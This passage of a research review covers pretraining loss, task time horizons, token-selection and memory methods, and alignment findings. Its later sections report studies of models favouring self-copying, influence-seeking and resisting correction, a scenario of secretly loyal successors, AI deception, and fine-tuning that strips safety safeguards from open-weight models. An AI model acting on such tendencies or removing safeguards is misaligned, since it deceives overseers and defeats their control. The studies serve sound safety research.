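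| Training corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Other, including health and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29%, then under 5% | 16%, then under 5% | 19%, then under 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21%, then 12% | 8%, then 2% | 4%, then level |
| Nemotron-CC | 21%, then 4% | 9%, then level | 8%, then level |

On Nemotron-CC, scaling reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.56 for science and technology and from 3.16 to about 1.61 for the humanities, which narrowed the differences between subjects. Because each subject mixes recall with reasoning, the comparison doesn't show which of these two abilities the models learned first.

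Held and colleagues traced much of MMLU's reputation for unpredictable jumps to the way people ask the questions. Computing power explained 28% of the variation in loss when they scored only the letter of the chosen answer, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. The models' accuracy was almost as high with the full text as with the letter alone.

Their next comparison used written English from different countries, with American English as the baseline. Prediction improved on every variety, but at different rates. For each tenfold increase in computing power, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5% on American English, while Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8% and Sri Lankan English by 0.5 to 0.9%. Singaporean English barely changed relative to American English. Across ten countries, the rate of improvement correlated strongly with the number of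 English speakers online when researchers collected the samples (0.82 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

This agrees with the idea that models learn common patterns first, since countries with more people online probably contribute more text. Larger models changed the gaps between countries, but training a model with 40 million parameters on more text left them almost the same. This second result fits less well, because if models learn common patterns first, more text should also help them reach rarer ones. Such a small model may have had no capacity left for rarer patterns.

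The third comparison used 154 sets of questions from Anthropic about risky behaviour. Held and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to answers in line with each kind of risk. As computing power grew, models gave slightly more probability to answers that favoured improving themselves, gaining influence and copying themselves. The probability for scheming hardly changed, with shifts of between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power. The probability for resisting correction fell by 0.03 to 0.39 points. These changes are very small, as all the probabilities stayed close to 50%, and they show which answers models favour rather than what models would do.

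### The record since 2021

The best-known measure of progress over this period comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system is expected to complete half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.

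*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and estimates that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's (2026) revised estimates, published in January, put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Its tracker now lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR thinks 16 hours is the most its current tasks can measure reliably.

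The horizon grew at a fairly steady rate, although it may have grown faster from 2024, so progress has not stalled. There is also no sign of the late surge, in which reasoning would have barely improved for years before leaping ahead. Steady doubling can still feel sudden to users, because going from two minutes to four makes little practical difference, while going from four hours to eight covers a working day.

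nost's forecast did better on how models would improve than on what would come of it. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the gains came mainly from greater reliability and from adapting to mistakes, together with better logical reasoning and use of tools. As janus had argued, reliability alone can make a great difference on long tasks. Suppose a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate $r$ per minute of human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-rt}$, so its 50% horizon is

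$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{r}$$

A horizon of 3.5 minutes corresponds to one fatal error about every 5 minutes, and a horizon of 320 minutes to one every 7.7 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, even if the model gains no new kind of ability. But adapting to mistakes involves more than making fewer of them, and it is hard to say that reasoning has led to little in systems that finish hours of skilled work.

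METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the measure's original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task.

### How much of this is prediction

METR tests finished products, which developers have trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a longer horizon doesn't show how much prediction alone can achieve. The possible speed-up from 2024 is especially hard to interpret because it coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The latest estimates also don't include an early base model for comparison. METR left out several older models and says that some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

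Krajewski et al. and Held et al. avoid this problem by using only pretrained models. The prediction errors Krajewski et al. report for their largest models imply roughly 58% accuracy on the arithmetic word problems and 33% on the programming tasks. Prediction can therefore teach a model some multi-step reasoning if the corpus contains enough of it. However, these tasks are far shorter than those in METR's collection, and the models are much smaller than today's leading systems.

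Liu suggests that pretraining could continue until a model can write fluently for long enough to check and correct its own reasoning, and that post-training could then take over. The model may reach this point at a particular loss, but Liu offers this only as a hypothesis.

Even a direct test of a current base model would be hard to interpret, because a wrong answer may mean only that the model misread the prompt. nost recommended first giving the model a little training on the task, and pointed out that adjusting a very small part of the network often works about as well as adjusting all of it. If so little training produces good reasoning, the model probably gained the ability in pretraining. A long run of reinforcement learning provides less clear evidence, because it could be adding new abilities as well as bringing out old ones.

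## Ways to make training favour what people want

The pretraining loss does not account for how important information is, but developers can do so elsewhere. They already do when they choose documents for quality or safety and when they design post-training. Researchers have also tried selecting individual tokens, changing what the model predicts or the input it predicts from, moving facts out of the parameters, and rewarding reasoning during pretraining. Each method requires a person or rule to decide what matters.

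### Choosing which tokens count

Even a good document contains some useless tokens. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, give the example of a sentence about a farm with 35 hens and 12 pigs. A timestamp and a username interrupt the sentence before it gives the total, 47. Deleting such tokens could change what a text means, so their method, Rho-1, leaves the text alone and trains the model to predict only part of it:

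1. Train a reference model on a small body of carefully chosen text. For mathematics, the researchers used 0.5 billion tokens, partly written by GPT models and partly chosen by people.
2. For each token in the main corpus, subtract the reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training. The difference is the token's excess loss.
3. In each batch, keep the tokens with the highest excess loss and average the loss over those alone. The model still reads the other tokens as context.

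The losses in this table are invented, and the last row adds the sculptor's birthplace to the farm example.

| Token | Loss of the model in training | Loss of the reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits | 0 |
| a digit in the timestamp | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| 47 | 5 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Ludlow | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |

A token has a high excess loss when the reference model, which trained on the chosen text, can predict it and the model being trained can't yet. "Ludlow" scores zero because mathematical text doesn't mention Marian Pryce. If the reference model had trained on biographies of artists, "Ludlow" might have had the highest score in the batch, so whoever chooses the reference text decides which tokens count as important.

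Lin and colleagues continued training two existing models on mathematical web pages, keeping 60% of the tokens for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and 70% for Mistral 7B. Across nine mathematics tests, TinyLlama averaged 38.1% with Rho-1 and 21.6% with ordinary training, while Mistral averaged 66.2% with Rho-1 and 55.8% with ordinary training. When they trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, it averaged 6.8 points higher across 15 tests with Rho-1 than with ordinary training.

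The ordinary models had no access to the curated text in any form, so these comparisons partly measure the value of that text. Another experiment removed this advantage by training the reference model on the same web pages as the main model. The researchers then scored tokens by the reference model's loss and uncertainty, aiming only to filter out noise. The table compares the results for TinyLlama on the six tests that both experiments used.

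| How the researchers selected tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| No selection | 21.5% |
| Reference model trained on the same web pages | 24.8% |
| Reference model trained on curated mathematics | 44.1% |

Filtering out noise gained about 3 points, while selecting tokens with the help of the curated text gained more than 22.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, found almost no benefit from Rho-1 when they trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on general text. Over nine tests, Rho-1 averaged 38.53%, against 38.52% for ordinary training. This wasn't an exact repeat, because Lin and colleagues had started from trained models and gained most on mathematics. Some scores were also close to what guessing would give, which left little room for a difference.

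Bal and colleagues' own method needs no reference model. It keeps the tokens on which the model has the highest loss or is most uncertain, and its two versions averaged 39.4% and 39.0%. Difficulty is a doubtful guide to importance, though, because a random digit and an unknown birthplace are both hard to predict. The method needed fewer arithmetic operations to reach a given loss, but it took 9.9 to 11.7 hours, while ordinary training took 5.3. Rho-1 took nearly twice as long again.

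Skipping tokens saves little compute, so any benefit has to come from better learning. A transformer still has to process the whole text, and according to *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the only saving is in the final layer and is negligible in a very large model.

Researchers have also tried token selection in fine-tuning. *ssToken* (2025) calls the gains from using a reference model substantial but says more practical methods are needed. *Token Cleaning* (2025) tried a much stronger reference model and found no further improvement on two of its tests, so a stronger reference model doesn't reliably select better tokens.

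### Tokens that need distant context

A rule about the text itself can also determine which tokens are important. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives extra weight to tokens that a model predicts differently when it can use more of the preceding text. In the paper's example, a character in *One Hundred Years of Solitude* reappears after 10,000 tokens. A model that can use only the previous 8,000 tokens has a loss of 4.84 on the start of his name, while one that can use 32,000 has a loss of 3.76.

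The score is the absolute difference between the two losses, 1.08 here. Tokens that are easy or hard for both models score close to zero. In one version of the method, the researchers rescale the scores to average 1 and mix them with equal weights:

$$w_i = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the rescaled score and $\lambda$ sets how close the weights are to equal. In another version, the highest-scoring tokens share all the weight and the rest get none. The short-context losses can come from a separate frozen model or from the model being trained, run with a shortened context.

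They used these weights to extend Llama 3 8B's context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The table compares ordinary training with the version that gives low-scoring tokens no weight. LongBench and RULER test how well a model uses long texts, while MMLU uses short questions.

| Weights | LongBench | RULER | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44.4 | 89.9 | 63.4 |
| Scored with a frozen model | 45.1 | 90.4 | 63.7 |
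| Scored with the model in training | 46.5 | 90.4 | 60.2 |

The gains were small, and the version that did best on long texts lost about 3 points on MMLU.

Unequal weights can also distort a model's probabilities. For a given context, let $p(x)$ be the true probability of token $x$ and $w(x)$ its weight. The weighted loss is lowest when the model's probability is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,w(y)}$$

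If two continuations are equally likely but one has three times the weight in training, the model with the lowest loss assigns them probabilities of 75% and 25%. Helm and colleagues point out that equal weights would be preferable with unlimited data, because the true distribution would then have the lowest loss. With a finite corpus, a developer may accept some distortion so that the model learns the chosen patterns sooner.

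### Predicting in every direction

Weighting tokens doesn't change what the model predicts them from, which is always the text before them. By the chain rule, the probability of two tokens can be written in either order:

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) = P(x_2)\,P(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each token only from the tokens before it. Training on "Marian Pryce was born in Ludlow" teaches the model to produce the town from the name, but not the name from the town. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) defines the curse as a model's failure to give a text the same probability when it predicts the tokens in a different order. The best-known case is the reversal curse, in which a model can recall a fact only in the order it learned it.

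The first test used invented pairs of keys and values. Ordinary models learned to give the value for a key every time, but never the key for a value. Adding a copy of the text with all its tokens reversed didn't help, because it also reversed the tokens within each name. Reversing the order of names while keeping each name intact worked, but a developer must first identify the names.

Their preferred objective hides a random share of each passage, from none to all of it, and trains the model to fill in what is missing. Models trained this way solved the invented pairs in both directions. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, they named the person from a birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% for models trained the ordinary way.

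Results on real text were much weaker. The researchers trained models on Wikipedia passages, then asked them questions that either followed the order of the text or reversed it.

| Model | Questions in the order of the text | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the passages | 21% | 5.2% |
| 100 million parameters, ordinary objective | 14% | 4.3% |
| 100 million parameters, random hiding | 11% | 7.9% |

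Fine-tuning barely changed how well Mistral answered reversed questions. Kitouni and colleagues conclude that reliable retrieval "cannot be solved with scale". *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports the same failure in small transformers, even with much smaller token representations, which suggests that the failure doesn't depend on one design.

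The claim about scale goes beyond what these experiments show. The two ordinary models differ in their earlier training as well as their size, and the larger one has only 7 billion parameters. A bigger corpus is also more likely to contain a fact in both orders, and the ordinary loss then rewards learning both. Kitouni and colleagues make an exception for cases where the model has already seen the right sequence of tokens. The curse should therefore matter most for rare facts, which may appear in only one order.

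Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on reasoning, uses a task from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. The model reads a list of connections that form several paths from one starting point, then has to list the points on the path to a given destination. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because after that the model can follow the connections. During training it receives the correct earlier steps, so it can predict the later ones without learning to plan. Ordinary models chose the right path 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model trained by random hiding always chose it.

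Random hiding also trains the model to predict trivia in every direction, so it doesn't make training favour important tokens. The predictions are also harder to learn. In the biography experiment, reversed recall kept improving long after forward recall was perfect. The researchers suggest introducing the harder predictions gradually.

### Keeping facts in a database

Karpathy's cognitive core would look up facts instead of storing them, and researchers have begun to train models this way. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) put facts in a database and leave the retrieved values out of the training loss. In the sculptor example, the model would learn to query the database for Marian Pryce's birthplace. Failing to predict "Ludlow" would no longer add 10 bits to the loss, so training would no longer push the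 model to memorise it.

Zhao and colleagues report that their models are competitive with much larger ones on standard benchmarks, and people can inspect and edit the database. This suggests that a model can perform well with fewer facts in its parameters, but a good score with a database attached doesn't show that the freed capacity improved the model's reasoning. The developers also have to decide which phrases count as facts.

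*Co-LMLM* (2026) relaxes the fixed format of the earlier database. It moves factual phrases into a searchable index, and the model learns when and how to search it while learning next-token prediction. According to the paper, most systems that retrieve documents leave the facts in the parameters and just add text to the prompt.

*MLP Memory* (2025) instead trains a separate network to imitate a search through the whole pretraining corpus, then blends that network's predictions with the language model's. A searchable store of 5 billion tokens can take up 40 TB, while a 1-billion-parameter memory network for the same tokens takes up 4 GB. The method adds a memory to an existing model to improve recall, so it doesn't test whether forgetting helps.

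### A lookup table for common phrases

A more direct test comes from DeepSeek and Peking University. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that transformers use several early layers just to recognise a familiar name or stock phrase. They added a module called Engram that looks up such phrases in a large table:

1. The last few tokens serve as a key, after the system removes differences such as capital letters.
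2. A fixed formula turns the key into positions in the table, and the module retrieves the lists of numbers stored there.
3. A gate compares these numbers with the model's current activations and decides how much of the retrieved information to add.

The gate's value is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h^{\top} k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the rescaled list of current activations, $k$ is a rescaled key computed from the retrieved numbers, $d$ is the length of each, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On a history page, "New Deal" should retrieve something about Roosevelt. An advertisement for a "new deal" on phones produces the same key, but the gate can close.

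Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks (experts). They held total parameters and computation per token constant and varied how they divided the parameters inactive for each token between experts and Engram's lookup table. The loss was lowest with 20–25% in the table. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, it fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109, or about 0.02 bits per token. Putting too much in the table raised the loss, because looking up phrases can't replace computation.

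They then trained a model with 27 billion parameters in the same way.

| Test | Gain over the model without a table, in points |
|---|---|
| BBH, difficult reasoning puzzles | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 3.7 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 3.4 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 3.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 2.4 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 1.8 |

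The researchers emphasise that reasoning improved more than knowledge, although both mathematics tests improved less than MMLU did. A table of phrases has no obvious way to solve reasoning puzzles directly, so the reasoning gains need an explanation. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' layers and found that Engram freed the early layers from assembling familiar phrases, which left more of the network for other work. Engram also let attention concentrate on distant text, and the score on one test of finding several items in a long document rose from 84.2 to 97.0.

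Engram was trained with the ordinary loss, without labels marking any token as important. The designers decided only that short, fixed patterns should have a place in the network where handling them takes less computation.

### How much a reward can teach

Reinforcement learning lets developers directly reward what they want, but it supplies very little information. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token supplies at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it.

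In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a pass-or-fail result. That result contains at most one bit of information on average, and reaches that maximum when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%.

| Kind of training | Most information per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 3 bits |
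| Reasoning tasks of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| Long tasks of a million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

These figures imply that pretraining supplies 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token. Ord gives a rounded range of 1,000 to 1 million times as much per hour of training.

The pretraining figure of 3 bits per token probably overstates useful learning, since about 2.4 bits of each token are random by the earlier estimate. Ord checks the figure against GPT-4's estimated size by assuming that each parameter can store about 30 bits, but Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits. At that capacity, GPT-4 could store only about 0.4 bits per training token. Even if a model learned only 0.3 useful bits per token in pretraining, that would still be 3,000 to 300,000 times the most these rewards could supply.

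Ord stresses that these are limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is of little use. Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt by scoring partial success.

A few bits can also greatly change a model's behaviour if pretraining has already taught it what to do. Suppose a base model checks its own work in one attempt out of 64. Selecting that habit takes only 6 bits, far fewer than teaching the model to check its work from scratch. A million attempts can supply at most a million bits, enough to specify many habits but only 100,000 facts of 10 bits each.

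Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at particular Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so an improvement on one test usually came with improvements elsewhere. Ord expects fewer of these unplanned abilities as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. If this hypothesis is right, losing them is a drawback of training only on what people have chosen.

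### Rewarding thought during pretraining

Some researchers have tried to combine the breadth of pretraining with rewards for reasoning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text, and it gets a reward only if the prediction is right.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a finer reward, the amount by which a thought improves the prediction:

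$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the true next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $c$ is the thought, and $\bar{p}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. Suppose a text says that one box of eggs costs £3 and is about to give the price of five. If the copy gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 and the model gives it 1/2 after working out 5 × 3, the thought's reward is 2 bits. The model samples several thoughts at each chosen position, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

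This reward still comes from predicting ordinary text, but it concentrates training on tokens that the model can work out by thinking, without anyone having to label them. For example, thinking can help the model predict a price that follows from earlier figures, but not Marian Pryce's birthplace if the model has never come across it.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues continued the training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either with this reward or by ordinary pretraining on the same text.

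| Average score | Before | Ordinary pretraining | Rewarded thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 24.4% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| Science | 34.5% | 32.0% | 39.7% |
| Overall | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| Overall, after identical post-training | 39.3% | 39.9% | 42.5% |

The advantage in mathematics was only about one point. Most of the overall lead came from science, where ordinary pretraining made the model worse. The science tests also count twice in the overall average, because it includes two ways of scoring them. The lead shrank after post-training but didn't disappear. Writing thoughts takes extra computation, so the researchers also ran a comparison in which ordinary pretraining got 35 times as much text to compensate. They report that training with rewarded thoughts still did better.

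### Less noise or more capacity

These experiments can help separate two versions of the original complaint. If unwanted tokens use up capacity that reasoning needs, a model of the same size that trains on all of them should stay worse however long it trains. If they mainly add noise and slow learning, the model should catch up with enough data.

The Rho-1 results fit slower learning better than a shortage of capacity. DeepSeekMath 7B trained on 500 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged 68.4% on Lin and colleagues' nine tests, slightly above the 66.2% that Rho-1 reached with 15 billion. A model of the same size could therefore match Rho-1 without this kind of token selection, although DeepSeekMath's developers had gathered a much larger mathematical corpus. Rho-1 helped the smaller TinyLlama more than it helped Mistral, as a shortage of capacity would predict, but Mistral's scores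 were already much higher and had less room to rise.

Engram provides better evidence that routine patterns compete with reasoning. Its gain seems to have come from freeing layers and attention for other work. It didn't come from extra storage, since the total number of parameters stayed the same. The patterns involved were common phrases, not obscure facts, so the result supports the complaint that models waste computation more than the complaint that they fill their memory with trivia.

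The largest gain, which made up most of Rho-1's lead in mathematics, came from specifying in the training procedure which kind of text people wanted the model to be good at. The benefit was narrow, and Rho-1 led by only about 2 points for either model on MMLU's science and technology questions, which were less like the curated mathematics.

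## What this means for alignment

A model can get better at mathematics without getting better at doing what people intend. It helps if the model has concepts people would recognise, such as harm and consent, and the model has to act on them. Text written by people can teach those concepts, but it also contains mistakes, dangerous facts and stories about machines that turn on their makers.

### Extracting human values

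The alignment researchers who predicted in 2021 that models would learn grammar before logic also explained why a model's concepts matter for safety. A model might predict text only from correlations between words, as in their Wikipedia example. Such a model would have no concept of harm for anyone to find by looking inside it. Its correct predictions would also depend on those correlations, so it could fail when the world stopped resembling its training text.

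Scaling could hide this weakness. A larger corpus covers more of the questions people think of asking, so a model may seem to have generalised when its training data only contained similar text. It might fail if the world changed a great deal, perhaps because of the actions of an AI system built on it. The researchers thought human concepts would make such failures easier to predict, but wouldn't prevent all of them.

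Their most ambitious proposal was to extract a model of human values from a language model. Predicting novels, court judgments and letters of complaint requires some idea of what people approve of. If a language model represents this internally, developers might be able to use the representation to judge the actions of other AI systems. The researchers suggested three ways to reach it:

- Fine-tune the model on a rough substitute for human values, such as a set of labelled moral judgements, and hope that training connects the answers to the existing representation.
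- Use interpretability tools to find the part of the network that contains it.
- Search for a prompt, made of numbers instead of words, that makes the model use that part.

Developers could also add training text that makes human values easier for the model to learn. Nobody would then have to write those values down, which is hard because they are complicated and often conflict. The researchers put the chance of success at about 10%. They saw the result as a weakly aligned system that could help people find a more reliable method.

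A system that searches for highly rated actions will also find mistakes in the ratings. Suppose the extracted model rates 1,000 plans and is right about 999 of them, but gives its highest rating to a disastrous one. Someone who checks ten plans at random has a 1% chance of finding the error, but a system that looks for the highest rating will choose the disastrous plan every time. The researchers therefore expected developers to use the extracted model as one of several components rather than optimise against it directly.

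The Othello and Claude experiments support the assumption that prediction can produce usable internal concepts. But the models trained on taxi routes learned maps that worked on ordinary journeys and failed on detours. A system searching for unusual plans would apply its model of human values to unfamiliar situations, where that model could fail in the same way.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

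Other alignment researchers replied that they had always expected language models to answer simple moral questions well, and that this was never the hard part of alignment. A system can understand ethics well enough to deceive people and still not base its decisions on that understanding.

Defenders of the idea agreed that such a system was possible, but asked why it should be the usual result. Developers could deliberately connect a system's planner to a language model. If someone shouted "stop" at a household robot, its planner could query the language model about what people want in that situation, and the answer would be that they want the robot to stop.

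The sceptics also doubted that the models of the time understood ethics consistently. They cited Delphi, a model that answers moral questions. It answered that saving 500 lives with 90% probability was better than saving 400 for certain, but gave the opposite answer when the question listed the options in reverse order. Larger models may be more consistent, but consistency wouldn't connect their knowledge to their decisions.

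*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this connection directly. Alignment midtraining continues pretraining, before post-training begins, on documents that describe how an AI system should behave. The researchers invented a job in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

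The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 choices. In the ambiguous examples, the ship the charter required was also the most profitable, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. In some runs, the researchers replaced 164 of these, or 2%, with examples that favoured the motive opposed to the documents. Finally, they tested the models on choices where the ship the charter required was not the most profitable one.

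| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favoured profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

The 2% changed what the model did, but in conversation the two models that had read about the charter remained much alike. Both could recall its clauses, and they were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

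Log loss helps explain why so few examples had such a large effect. If the model starts fine-tuning with a probability of 0.99 on the charter's ship, each ambiguous example adds 0.0145 bits of loss, or about 116 bits for all 8,028 of them. If the model gives the profitable ship a probability of 0.01, each conflicting example adds 6.6 bits, or about 1,090 bits in total. The conflicting examples, 2% of the data, would account for about 90% of the loss, so they would have the most influence on training.

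It was reasonable for the model to follow these examples, since they were the only ones in fine-tuning that distinguished the two motives. Real post-training data may also contain a few examples that reward the wrong motive, and developers wouldn't notice the problem by asking the model about its values.

### Reproducing human mistakes

As nost pointed out, a model that has learned the right answer may still give a wrong one, because it is predicting the text of a writer who would get it wrong.

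Take a user who pastes in the worksheet "6 × 7 = 42, 6 × 9 = 56, 8 × 8 = 62, 7 × 8 =" and wants the last answer. The second and third answers are wrong. Assume that a base model has learned that 90% of worksheets come from careful writers, who get 1% of answers wrong, and the other 10% from struggling pupils, who get 40% wrong. Its probability for the right answer is

$$P(56 \mid \text{worksheet}) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{worksheet})\, P(56 \mid w)$$

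Here $w$ is the kind of writer. The probability that a careful writer gives one right answer and then two wrong ones is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0001. For a struggling pupil, it is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.096. Struggling pupils are rarer, but there is still a 99% chance that one of them wrote this worksheet, so the model gives 56 a probability of only about 60%. If the first three answers had all been right, this would be 98%, even though the model has learned the same multiplication table in both cases.

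*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) notes the same problem in programming, where a model given badly written code is likely to continue it badly, even if the user wants good code.

Post-training corrects this by changing whose text the model predicts. In instruction tuning, developers can pair questions that contain mistakes with good answers, so the model learns to write as a competent assistant. Reinforcement learning corrects the model more directly when a program can check the answer. On worksheets like this one, a model that imitated the pupil would get the reward about 60% of the time, while one that always multiplied correctly would get it every time.

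Post-training probably corrects the model less well where nobody can reliably check the answer. If people reward whatever seems right to them, the model gets as much reward for repeating a mistake they share as for telling the truth. Post-training also leaves the model able to imitate poor writers, which it needs to do when someone asks for a convincing school story. It's unclear how often finished models still imitate them when nobody wants it.

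### Labelling bad text during pretraining

Korbak and colleagues tried to deal with bad text during pretraining. In their most successful method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of text. People then start their prompts with the "good" marker so that the model produces text like the examples marked "good".

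Researchers compared conditional training and four other methods with ordinary pretraining, using models with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of text. The aims were to avoid offensive language, avoid revealing personal information, and follow a style guide for Python code. The average probability that a model's text was offensive, as estimated by a classifier, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training, and the model did about as well on tests of general ability. Removing the bad text produced a better score only for Python style.

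Introducing the markers early also helped. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that, on prompts designed to provoke bad responses, models that had the markers throughout pretraining always did better than models that had them only for the last 330 million tokens, about a tenth of the total. They usually did better than models that had them for the last 1.6 billion tokens, about half.

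These models were very small, even by the standards of 2023. The same classifier labelled the training text and measured offensive language, so any offensive text it consistently missed wouldn't show up in the scores. Developers have since kept the ordinary loss for most pretraining. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, without giving precise details.

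### Filtering dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether such filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually add safeguards to these models after pretraining, but a few hundred steps or fewer of further fine-tuning can undo them. A model that never learned the dangerous facts should be harder to misuse this way.

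For safety, the researchers measured knowledge of biology related to biological weapons, not instructions for making them. They used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. In the last stage of training, a milder filter used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that contained the terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

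They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. On the standard test of what these models knew, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model didn't see the choices together, and there the filtered models did no better than guessing. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general abilities.

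The filtered models also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That is over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly broke those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

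Filtering is limited because a model can still use facts it reads in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. Adding a post-training safeguard reduced this effect, but no combination of filtering and safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage used together. This matters less for a model available only through a company's website. The company could keep the dangerous facts in a separate database that only trusted users can search. This would be a safety use for the external memory that Karpathy and others want for different reasons.

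The results fit the finding by Gu and colleagues that models don't learn facts that appear below a certain frequency. A filter may not have to catch every document if the ones it misses are too rare for the model to learn from. But this threshold is lower for larger models. If the exponent Gu and colleagues measured held at this scale, a model 100 times larger could learn a fact that appeared about 200 times less often. A filter that works for a model with 6.9 billion parameters could therefore miss too much for a much larger one.

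Filtering seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as using offensive language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. They suggest that a model may need to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. Precise scientific knowledge is different because it comes from a few documents, and a model can't easily reconstruct it without them.

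### Text about AI

A base model that has to continue a document as "an AI assistant" will draw on the text about AI systems in its corpus, including science fiction about machines that deceive people and research papers warning that AI systems might do so. Developers don't want assistants to copy these machines, but the training loss rewards predicting what the machines do next.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One used ordinary web text, and another used text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. In one set of documents, AI systems behaved badly in difficult situations, and in the other they considered behaving badly and chose not to.

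The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The researchers wrote artificial documents about the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not about those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

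| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
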